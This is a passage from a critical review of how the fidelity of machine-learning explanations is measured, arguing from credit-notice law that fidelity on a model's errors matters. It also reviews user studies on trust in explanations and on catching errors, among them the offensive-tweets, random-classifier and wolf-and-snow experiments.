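where F1 measures task performance and E averages two versions each of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better. The researchers use values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for α. This score does contain fidelity, unlike some composites with similar formulas.

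The composite rescales each component so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This is awkward because, if the rescaling covers the models under comparison, adding a model can change the scores of the others. In a simplified version with one fidelity measure and α = 0.5, suppose one model has an F1 of 0.90 and a fidelity of 0.30, and another has an F1 of 0.88 and a fidelity of 0.34. Both score 0.5, because each is best on one measure and worst on the other. If a third model with an F1 of 0.60 and a fidelity of 0.32 is added, the first model still scores 0.5, but the second rises to 0.97 because its rescaled F1 goes from 0 to 0.93.

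Some researchers also publish the components. *AI-Driven Predictive Analytics Approach for Early Prognosis of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024) reports a "Fidelity Accuracy Index" for three models and lists plain fidelity beside it, so readers can see how faithful each explanation is without relying on the index.

Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, also use a weighted sum:

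score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × explanation quality.

The researchers measured explanation quality as agreement with human annotation, which reflects plausibility rather than fidelity. In one dataset, experts marked the pixels that show kahikatea, a conifer native to New Zealand. For a dataset of bird photographs, the researchers used boxes drawn around the birds. They computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

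They tested seven neural networks with four attribution methods and report that accurate networks have better explanations. The eight correlations between accuracy and explanation quality ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, depending on the dataset and attribution method. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.754 to pass the usual significance test, and only one of the eight does. Many of the explanations were also poor, with quality scores from 0.47 to 0.63 on the tree photographs.

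The researchers then used the sum to choose among versions of a network. They trained each network on about 107 tree photographs, saved a version after each of 50 rounds and picked the one with the highest score on about 53 other photographs. They measured its accuracy on the remaining 70% of the photographs and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Network | Explanation quality alone (α = 0) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Accuracy alone (α = 1) |
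|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.95% | 82.06% | 81.18% |
| DenseNet | 81.37% | 82.09% | 82.42% |
| Inception-V3 | 76.87% | 82.23% | 82.20% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.08% | 82.99% | 82.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.64% | 83.68% | 83.43% |
| SqueezeNet | 77.28% | 81.92% | 82.01% |
| VGG-11 | 83.71% | 84.64% | 84.42% |

Equal weights did better than accuracy alone for five networks and worse for two, with an average gain of about 0.2 percentage points. Jia and colleagues report an advantage for every network except SqueezeNet, but that requires picking the best α for each network after seeing the test results. Even then, no network gains as much as one percentage point. The method probably helps mainly when the validation set is so small that many versions have nearly the same accuracy.

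The study uses explanations to judge models, whereas Yang and colleagues asked how to use model performance to judge explanations. It is reasonable for a faithful heatmap to score low in the study, because a network that recognises trees by the sky behind them is a bad choice, but the low score does not mean the heatmap is at fault. Yang and colleagues also warn against casually discarding explanations that conflict with what doctors know, because some may point to disease mechanisms that nobody has studied yet. Scoring explanations by their agreement with experts would penalise those as well.

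### Why an auditor needs the errors

The main objection to all these schemes is that they give less weight to explanations of wrong decisions, which are the ones an auditor most needs to be faithful. If a lender gives true reasons for every justified refusal and invents reasons for every wrongful one, an evaluator who counts only correct decisions will give its notices a perfect fidelity score.

The United States rules on refusal notices, described earlier, set a different requirement. The duty to give reasons dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official commentary, under which no factor that was a principal reason "may be excluded from disclosure". The passages they quote make no exception for refusals that turn out to be mistaken.

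The rule's purposes also weigh against an exception. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons. When a lender refuses a creditworthy applicant because of her origin, the refusal is both discrimination and a model error, so a score that excludes errors would not penalize a false reason for it. The notices should also help applicants find and correct mistakes in their records, which matters most when the refusal was wrong.

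The duty still applies after recent changes in regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, then withdrew that guidance in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2026 rule narrowed other parts of the regulation but kept the notification requirements, and neither the withdrawal nor the rule affected the commentary they rely on.

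A notice can fail a wrongly refused applicant even when none of its reasons are invented, as an example from the same paper shows. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

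If the record overstates how much credit she uses, correcting it would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. But the notice gives her no reason to check that entry. An evaluator who gave no weight to wrongful refusals would never count her case as a failure. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that notices should always rank factors by the effect of changing each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing just one has no effect, so the ranking would give neither any weight.

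Someone who wants to learn about the task can object that a model's errors are noise. A trainee loan officer studying a model to find out what predicts repayment gains nothing from a faithful copy of its postcode rule and may start using the rule herself, so she would learn more from surrogate B.

This reply is sound, but it supports scoring surrogates by task accuracy more than by weighted fidelity. Suppose surrogate C copies every output of the model, including all 200 errors. B and C both have a fidelity of 1 on the cases the model gets right, but B's task accuracy is 0.90 and C's is 0.80, so scoring by task accuracy correctly ranks B higher. The argument for weighting is stronger for single-case attributions, because an attribution has no task accuracy of its own. A biologist looking for signs of a disease could reasonably study only the attributions for correctly classified patients,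 as long as she remembers that a model can classify a patient correctly for bad reasons.

### Reporting two fidelities

An evaluator can serve both kinds of user by reporting fidelity separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. The auditor can then use the figure for errors, and anyone who wants a weighted score can calculate it from the two figures with their own weights.

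Research on demographic groups offers a precedent. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how well explanations matched neural networks and logistic regression models on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They defined one fidelity gap as the difference between average fidelity and fidelity for the worst-served group, and another as the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups.

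The gaps were largest for neural networks. LIME's explanations of a network that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam had the lowest fidelity for one racial group, at 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicts income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the average. With LIME, the gaps for logistic regression were much smaller, at most 2.4 points. Average fidelity was above 85% for all the models, so the averages alone did not reveal these gaps.

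The income figures also show that an average can hide a problem affecting most people. With two groups, the worse-served group's distance from the average equals the other group's share of the data multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here the distance is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other sex made up about a third of the data and the worse-served sex about two-thirds. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the group with the worst explanations was not always the minority.

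In a separate study of six explanation methods, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (*Fairness via Explanation Quality*, 2022) found that explanations differed between groups, mostly in fidelity and in the number of features used. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. Its explanations for men show this, so doctors use their own judgment. Its explanations for women wrongly cite fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. The harm comes from unfaithful explanations of a bad model, and an average fidelity score dominated by other cases could easily hide them.

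The same two gaps can be computed when the groups are the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Surrogates A and B both have an ordinary fidelity of 0.90. A is less faithful on the correct cases, where its fidelity is 0.025 below average, while B is less faithful on the errors, where its fidelity is 0.40 below average. The gap between groups is 0.125 for A and 0.50 for B.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps by retraining LIME's surrogates with extra weight on examples that a first attempt had got wrong. This approach, nearly the opposite of discounting difficult cases, reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets when the model was a neural network, but did not remove them. They recommend that practitioners analyse fidelity separately for each group. Their evidence that the gaps harm people is weaker, because it comes from a simulated admissions officer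 whose behaviour they based on user studies of a different task.

A few researchers already examine errors separately, although not always to measure fidelity. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) showed people heatmaps for misclassified images, asked whether the explanations seemed justified, and called a method reliable if people agreed. This measures how convincing an explanation of an error is, so a method could do well by making errors look sensible.

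When attribution fidelity is reported separately for correct and incorrect predictions, a model's low confidence on its errors can lower the comprehensiveness and deletion scores for that group. Measuring the relative drop in confidence, as Soft-CAM does, removes part of this effect. Comparing each group's score with the score of random rankings on the same cases would also help.

A good model also makes few errors to test on. With ten errors in the test set and a fidelity on errors of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. A surrogate whose true fidelity on errors is 0.5 would copy seven or more of the ten about 17% of the time, and so could look fairly faithful. Ten errors are still enough to tell surrogate A from surrogate B, since B would copy all ten only about once in a thousand tests.

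Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 100 model errors, which means about 2,000 labelled cases for a model with 95% accuracy. Evaluators with fewer cases should publish the counts, such as "five of ten errors copied" rather than "0.5", so that readers can see how small the sample is.

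## Whether people prefer faithful explanations

Yang and colleagues wrote that people always prefer faithful explanations, but then doubted that this holds for models that perform poorly. Researchers have studied the question by measuring stated preference, stated trust and trusting behaviour, which often give conflicting results. For example, a loan officer might say which of two explanations she prefers, rate her trust in the model on a questionnaire, or give up her own decision for the model's.

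Most experiments measure trust, but trust in a model is a poor measure of which explanations people prefer when the model is wrong. An officer may be glad to have an explanation that correctly shows the model refuses people because of their postcodes, yet trust the model less as a result.

Fidelity is also hard to vary by itself, because an unfaithful explanation usually looks different too. Suppose one notice truthfully cites an applicant's debts and another falsely cites her shoe size. If officers trust the model more after reading about the debts, they may be doing so because the explanation is true, or only because shoe size is an absurd reason to give. An experiment could separate the two by varying fidelity while keeping plausibility the same.

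### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied both the accuracy of a model and the fidelity of its explanations. They asked 327 people to play a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets by hand, then labelled the same 15 again with a classifier's label shown on each. The researchers had 286 usable sets of answers across nine conditions, or about 32 in each.

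The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The worst was a copy of the best one, but trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw only the classifier's label. Others also saw four highlighted words, either the four that influenced the classifier most or four random ones. To check fidelity, the researchers deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the classifier again, which is a version of the sufficiency test. The classifiers gave the same label at least 97% of the time from the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time from the random ones.

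The participants then filled in a trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected stated trust far more than fidelity did. Stated trust was about 0.8 points higher on average for the best classifier than for the worst, but only 0.1 points higher for faithful highlights than for random ones, and that 0.1 came entirely from the 76% classifier. None of the explanations raised stated trust compared with showing no explanation.

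When the classifier was almost always wrong, participants trusted it no more with faithful highlights than with random ones. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot trick people into trusting a bad classifier. This may hold only for tasks that people can do themselves. The researchers used only tweets on which every annotator had agreed, so participants could easily see that the classifier's labels were wrong.

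The researchers measured trusting behaviour by how often people switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong. This is overreliance, so a higher rate is worse.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 76% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 3% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

For the best classifier, people's behaviour contradicted the trust they reported in the questionnaire. People who saw no explanation reported the most trust but were the least likely to agree with the classifier when it was wrong, while people who saw faithful highlights were the most likely.

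These figures rest on very few decisions, because each person had at most one chance to make this mistake with the best classifier. A rate of 0.36 therefore means about 11 people who saw faithful highlights changed one answer, compared with five or six who saw random highlights and two who saw none. The researchers report a significant difference between faithful highlights and no explanation. The difference between faithful and random highlights is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The researchers themselves call the behavioural results ambiguous and want others to validate the measure.

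Participants did notice something wrong with the random highlights on the 76% classifier. They rated their understanding of the classifier at 2.9 out of 5 with random highlights, compared with 3.8 with faithful ones. They also moved away from its label and towards the truth in 19% of the possible cases with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful ones. But four random words from a tweet are often words like "the" and "at", which look implausible as reasons. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of fidelity and plausibility, and the researchers recommend testing explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful.

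People can also misjudge a model in simpler ways. Participants rated the 97% classifier as more predictable than its reversed copy, although the copy always gives the opposite label and is therefore exactly as predictable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made it harder for 60 participants to judge how well a system performed. An explanation can thus lower trust in a model by making it seem less accurate than it is.

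### Altered charts of student performance

Wang, Zhou and colleagues built on this experiment at the University of Technology Sydney in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. They asked 30 people to predict students' grades using a model and a chart of the features behind its output. The charts came from LIME and from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The researchers adjusted some charts by hand to match a list of the model's most important features and altered others to differ from it. A third version had no chart. Each participant worked with every version.

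Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three versions. On the paper's measure of behaviour-based trust, the accurate and altered charts both did better than no chart and did not differ significantly from each other.

| Comparison of behaviour-based trust | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate chart and no chart | p = 0.048 | p = 0.003 |
| Altered chart and no chart | p = 0.048 | p < 0.001 |
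| Accurate chart and altered chart | not significant | not significant |

This result shows that people made better predictions with a chart than without one, but not that they trust any explanation, whether true or false. Wang and colleagues define behaviour-based trust as the share of appropriate decisions, so someone who sensibly ignored a false chart would score higher than someone who trusted it and made a mistake as a result.

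The accurate charts may not have been very faithful either. The list used as the standard came from permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls after shuffling one feature's values among the cases. This measure is an average over the dataset and depends on the true answers, so a chart adjusted to match it may no longer describe why the model gave a particular student a particular grade.

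The results are also uncertain because the analysis treated 90 scores from 30 people as if they came from 90 people. With a sample this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference between accurate and altered charts, so it does not show that people respond to both in the same way.

### An announced fidelity score

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, came closer to separating fidelity from plausibility. They told 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising a company or regulator on whether to adopt image classifiers. For each image, participants saw a highlighted region that was either relevant to the task or clearly irrelevant, and a fidelity score that was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Participants learned to read the score as the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation and the model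 agree.

Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Nothing depended on their advice, so this is stated trust.

Whether a participant counted as an expert depended on the task. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. They taught nobody to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, which the doctors already knew how to do. The table averages the published differences to show how many points each kind of information added to the rating.

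| Participants and task | Relevant region | High fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople: doctors judging butterflies | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Laypeople: students judging X-rays | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Experts: students judging butterflies | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Experts: doctors judging X-rays | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Experts responded mainly to whether the region was relevant. The researchers also taught both groups another butterfly task, in which a relevant region added 1.6 points in one group and 1.1 in the other, while a high fidelity score added less than 0.2 in either. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on how well an explanation fits their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on fidelity.

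The conclusion about laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four comparisons behind it is significant, the one with doctors judging butterflies. Students judging X-rays leaned the same way, but by too little to rule out chance. One student gave a sensible reason for using the number: "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

A careful reader would consider the region's relevance and the fidelity score together. With a fidelity score of 0.05, the region reveals almost nothing about the model, so its relevance should hardly matter. The doctors did give relevance somewhat less weight when the score was low. A relevant region raised their rating of an X-ray model by 1.81 points when the fidelity score was high and by 1.11 when it was low. A relevant region therefore still had about 60% of its effect when the explanation barely described the model.

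When the region is irrelevant, a high fidelity score confirms that the model relies on the wrong region, so the doctors should have rated the model lower with a high score than with a low one. Instead they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is practically no difference.

The doctors who judged butterflies without training did worse. When shown an irrelevant region, they rated the model 0.8 points higher if the fidelity score was high. They couldn't have known the region was irrelevant, but a high fidelity score isn't evidence that a model is good, and they seem to have read it as a grade for the model. One possible defense is that a company might reasonably prefer a model that comes with reliable explanations. Even so, Han and colleagues recommend developing simple fidelity scores for users, and this result suggests that such a score could make laypeople trust a badly flawed model more.

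The experiment has other limits:

- The researchers announced the fidelity of each explanation, so the results do not show whether anyone could have perceived it. They also invented the models, the highlighted regions and the scores.
- They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. The study therefore covers models with bad reasons, but not models that participants know to be unreliable.
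- They filtered participants by their answers. Experts had to classify all four images in a task correctly, and laypeople had to classify all four incorrectly. Someone guessing between two answers gets four wrong only once in 16 tries, yet the published averages fit samples of 20 doctors and all 22 students. Perhaps the researchers really excluded laypeople who got all four right.
- They give their significance threshold as 0.0001 and describe it as 0.05 divided by 36, which is actually about 0.0014. Their asterisks follow the larger figure, since they mark a p-value of 0.00077 as significant.

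When the region was relevant, a high fidelity score raised doctors' rating of an X-ray model by 0.82 points. The p-value of 0.0026 just misses the correct threshold, but a larger sample might well have confirmed the effect, so it would be too strong to say that doctors ignored fidelity.

The ratings also show why trust is not a measure of preference. The doctors rated an X-ray model about one point higher when an unfaithful explanation highlighted the right part of the lung than when a faithful one highlighted the wrong part. That is reasonable, because only the faithful explanation gave them a reason to reject the model, but it does not show which explanation they would rather have had.

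### Persuasive reasons for random outputs

Labelling offensive tweets is easy, but users often turn to a model for tasks where they cannot judge the answer themselves. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, tested whether misleading explanations raise trust in such tasks. Their 162 participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. After giving a first answer, each participant saw the prediction of a system called SAL3 and could change their answer.

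SAL3 was in fact a random classifier, and the researchers chose the cases so that it was right exactly half the time. Some participants saw only its predictions. Others also saw an explanation, for example that 86.36% of people with similar values for "the most influential features" had a low risk of stroke. The percentage was real, but no feature had influenced the prediction, so the explanation was plausible and completely unfaithful.

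Explanations of this kind raised both stated trust and trusting behaviour. The odds of giving a higher trust rating were 2.7 times as high with an explanation (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.3). When SAL3 disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching to its answer were 2.2 times as high with an explanation (1.04 to 4.6). The effect on behaviour is less certain because its interval almost includes 1, the value for no effect.

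People's confidence in their own answers mattered more. Participants with no confidence in their first answer switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. Confident participants switched about 10% of the time without an explanation and 14% with one.

No group in Sadeghi and colleagues' study saw faithful explanations, so the study does not show that people trust misleading explanations more than faithful ones. A faithful explanation would have been that SAL3 picked its answer at random, which would presumably have destroyed any trust in SAL3.

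The tweet experiment found no such rise in stated trust, even for faithful explanations. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations matter more when people cannot check the output. This is plausible, but their study did not include an easy task, so the argument rests on comparing different studies. The explanations also differed between studies, and a sentence with a precise percentage may be more persuasive than four highlighted words.

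Unfaithful explanations can also conceal a flaw in a model. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, describe how Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built explanations that misrepresented unfair models, tested whether users would believe the models were fair, and found that such explanations can raise people's trust. In the loan example, officers shown only surrogate B might understand it perfectly and still have no way to discover the postcode rule.

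Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, almost whatever the reason was. When complying had greater consequences, people paid attention, and an informative reason worked better than a meaningless one. By analogy, a loan officer might examine the reasons for refusing a large mortgage but accept almost any reason for refusing a small overdraft.

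Explanations sometimes raise stated trust whatever their form. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared rules, charts and written text as explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next. All three raised total scores on a trust questionnaire. The average rose from 56.4 to 59.9 with rules, about 0.2 points per question on what appears to be the same 19-question scale as in the tweet experiment. The study did not vary fidelity, so it cannot show whether false rules would have raised trust as much.

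### What people ask for

Studies of stated preference ask people what they want, but they usually vary the type of explanation and not its fidelity. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, presented people with scenarios in which a text classifier's output either matched or contradicted their expectations. One group picked the explanation they wanted from a list, and another described it in their own words.

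*The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* found that most people wanted no explanation when the output matched their expectations. The rest wanted to know which features of the text had led to the output. When the output was unexpected, people agreed less on what they wanted. Free-text answers slightly favoured an explanation of how the system works internally, but multiple-choice answers showed no such agreement. The way researchers ask the question therefore affects the preference they find.

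Interviews in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users need from explanations, support this. One participant said they might "not even waste my time" checking an explanation when the output was what they expected. A few participants still wanted reasons they could use, for instance to defend a house price to a buyer or to improve their health. They chose explanations by usefulness, and a false reason would not have helped them, whether or not they noticed it was false.

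Whether a user expects an output is not a reliable sign of whether it is correct. If a loan officer already thinks that people from a certain postcode default, she will expect the model to refuse them and may never ask why. She would then not notice that the model uses a postcode rule, even if she could see a faithful explanation of it with one click.

Preferences also change with the situation when the explanations come from the same system. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which explain why the program did one thing instead of another. They significantly preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others. In a fifth they leaned slightly towards contrastive explanations, and in a sixth they split into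 two groups with opposing preferences. It is therefore hard to claim that people generally prefer one kind of explanation, even when the choice is not between true and false ones.

### Violated expectations and job applicants

Expectations affect trust as well as preference. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to judge six job applicants from their CVs and a system's suitability ratings. The ratings were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half the participants also saw explanations of the ratings. The researchers measured trusting behaviour by how close each person's rating stayed to the system's.

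Participants reported more trust and behaved more trustingly when the ratings were accurate. The researchers attributed all of the effect on reported trust, and part of the effect on behaviour, to participants' sense that a rating had violated their expectations. This fits the tweet experiment, where accuracy mattered most and participants could judge each label for themselves.

Hunsicker and colleagues found that explanations kept participants closer to inaccurate ratings, although they had expected explanations to make the inaccuracy easier to notice. When the ratings were accurate, explanations made little difference to behaviour. For a wrongly rejected applicant, this would mean that giving the recruiter reasons made the rejection harder to overturn.

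The study did not vary fidelity, so it cannot show whether more faithful explanations would have avoided this. Its account of expectations is also less well supported than its findings on accuracy, because the researchers measured violated expectations but did not manipulate them, and made them central to the analysis only after preregistering a different one.

### Whether people can perceive fidelity

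A person refused a loan sees only her own details, the decision and the reasons given. The explanation's fidelity depends on what the model would have decided with other details, but she never sees those decisions. If one lender truthfully cites an applicant's debts as the reason and another does so falsely, their notices could be identical, so nobody could prefer the faithful one just by reading it.

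The applicant could test the notice if the lender let her change her details and run the model again. In the earlier example, only a different postcode reverses the refusal, so she would see that a notice that gave her debts as the reason was misleading. None of the experiments that varied fidelity gave participants such control, so they had to rely on an announced score or on how the explanation looked.

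*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image classifiers to use the relevant part of an image. Two could improve the fidelity of explanations, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Another made classifiers favour the object over the background but lowered fidelity. These tests involved no participants, but they suggest that a user who picks the most plausible explanation will not reliably pick the most faithful one.

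People can also draw false conclusions from faithful explanations. Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models whose workings are fully visible, then asked about both what each explanation stated and what it left open. A counterfactual explanation, for example, gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision, but not how important each feature is. Participants understood lists of feature importance and diagrams of the model's decisions best, but they also most often drew conclusions from them that the explanations didn't support. Participants who did this tended to be overconfident.

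People respond to things they can observe rather than to fidelity, such as whether the model agrees with them. In the experiment with the random classifier, participants' odds of being more confident in their final answer were about ten times as high when SAL3 had agreed with their first answer, but only about twice as high when it gave an explanation. People also respond to visible errors and to reasons that fit what they know. These cues are not always reliable signs of quality either. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, found that people's trust did not always follow the objective quality of the answers.

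This is a particular problem when a model is wrong for bad reasons, because a false notice citing debts will look more sensible to a loan officer than a faithful one citing a postcode. If she cannot tell which is faithful, she has good reason to prefer the false one. This prediction follows from how experts used the highlighted regions, but none of these experiments asked people to choose between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same error. They therefore provide no direct support for the claim that people always prefer faithful explanations. When two explanations look equally sensible, people could always prefer the faithful one only if they had some way to tell which one it was.

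## Whether faithful explanations help people catch errors

A loan officer may dislike an explanation but still find it useful if it helps her overturn wrongful refusals. Researchers measure usefulness by asking people to judge whether a model is fit for use, or to accept or reject its individual outputs. They usually compare people who see explanations with people who don't.

### Snow behind the wolves

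The best-known success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

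The researchers showed ten photographs and the classifier's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier was right about eight of the photographs, but it had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

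| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow, and all of them knew that the snow was background and not part of the animal. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students also never judged a good classifier, so it is unknown whether explanations would have made them distrust one.

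Another experiment in the paper did include a better model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to separate texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One relied partly on accidental clues such as authors' names, and the researchers removed many of these clues from the other's training data. The flawed classifier was right more often on the usual test set (94.0% against 88.6%), so anyone choosing by that test would have picked it, but it was right less often on a new collection of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%).

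Crowd workers saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose which of two classifiers they expected to do better in the real world. They chose well with every explanation method, and better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes words until the output changes. In a separate test on models whose workings are visible, LIME found more than 90% of the features the models used, while the greedy method missed many. The more faithful method was therefore also more useful, although the two tests used different models.

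Other workers marked words that the flawed classifier should ignore. After three rounds of retraining, each requiring about four minutes of work per person, the classifier did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers could identify words to ignore because an author's name is plainly a bad reason for classifying a text. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that explanations reveal a model's errors only to people who already know something about the task.

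### Flaws that nobody suspects

A model might detect arthritis in knee X-rays by reading a hospital tag in the image, and an engineer given the model may have no reason to suspect the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert such an engineer. Working with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

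To confirm that a model relied on such a signal, they added the signal to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model spurious if it moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared the explanations of spurious and normal models.

Attributions revealed visible signals such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for and the image contained the signal. They were less effective at revealing the blurred background. On images without the signal, the methods could not conclusively separate spurious models from normal ones, so an engineer who inspected only ordinary X-rays would probably have missed the problem.

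This failure can happen even when explanations are faithful, because a person who checks only a few may pick cases that don't reveal the flaw. If an X-ray has no tag, a tag cannot have pushed the model towards the tagged class, so even a perfectly faithful attribution may not reveal that the model relies on tags. In the loan example, the explanation of a decision about someone from an ordinary postcode might look sensible even if the model heavily penalises other postcodes.

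Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions sometimes pointed to the planted signal even when the model did not rely on it. These false alarms show a lack of fidelity, and they might lead an engineer who had learned to look for tags to reject a sound model.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned only one group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's outputs, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: an attribution, influential training examples, or a measure of how much the output depended on concepts chosen in advance.

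No explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the flaw. Among those who were warned, only the concept measure helped, and only for visible signals. The method can test for a concept such as "hospital tag" only after someone has thought of it, so it can only confirm an existing suspicion.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods on this task. The dispute matters for developers who can automate the search for these correlations. Other people may still overlook a clue even when the score shows that the explanation contains one.

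### Accepting more advice, right or wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people deciding one case at a time, on three datasets, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People and model together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

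A short calculation shows why greater acceptance did not improve accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, b the officer's accuracy without help, and c the share of cases that both get right. The model alone is right on a − c of all cases, and the officer alone on b − c. Suppose an explanation persuades her to adopt the model's answer in an extra share δ of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Then

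change in accuracy = δ(a − c) − δ(b − c) = δ(a − b).

If she and the model are equally accurate, the change is zero. For instance, if each is right on 80 of 100 applications and both are right on 70, each is right on ten that the other gets wrong. If she adopts the model's answer in another 30% of these disagreements, she corrects three of her mistakes and introduces three new ones.

With a better model, the same habit raises accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 applications, the model is right on 90, the officer on 70, and both on 65. If she adopts the model's answer in another 20% of their disagreements, she gains five correct decisions and loses one. Her accuracy rises by four points, although she misses one more of the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the model alone outperformed both the people and the best team.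 Those gains may have come from people accepting the model's answers more often, not from catching its errors.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who were given no model prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further. The model's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

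Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared more kinds of explanation in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their 286 participants answered questions about imaginary people with help from a virtual assistant, which gave the wrong answer to five of the 14 main questions. Each participant saw one of seven types of explanation or none. When the assistant was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

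| Study | Effect of explanations on accuracy | Effect on catching wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | No gain beyond the model's recommendation | People accepted more recommendations, including wrong ones |
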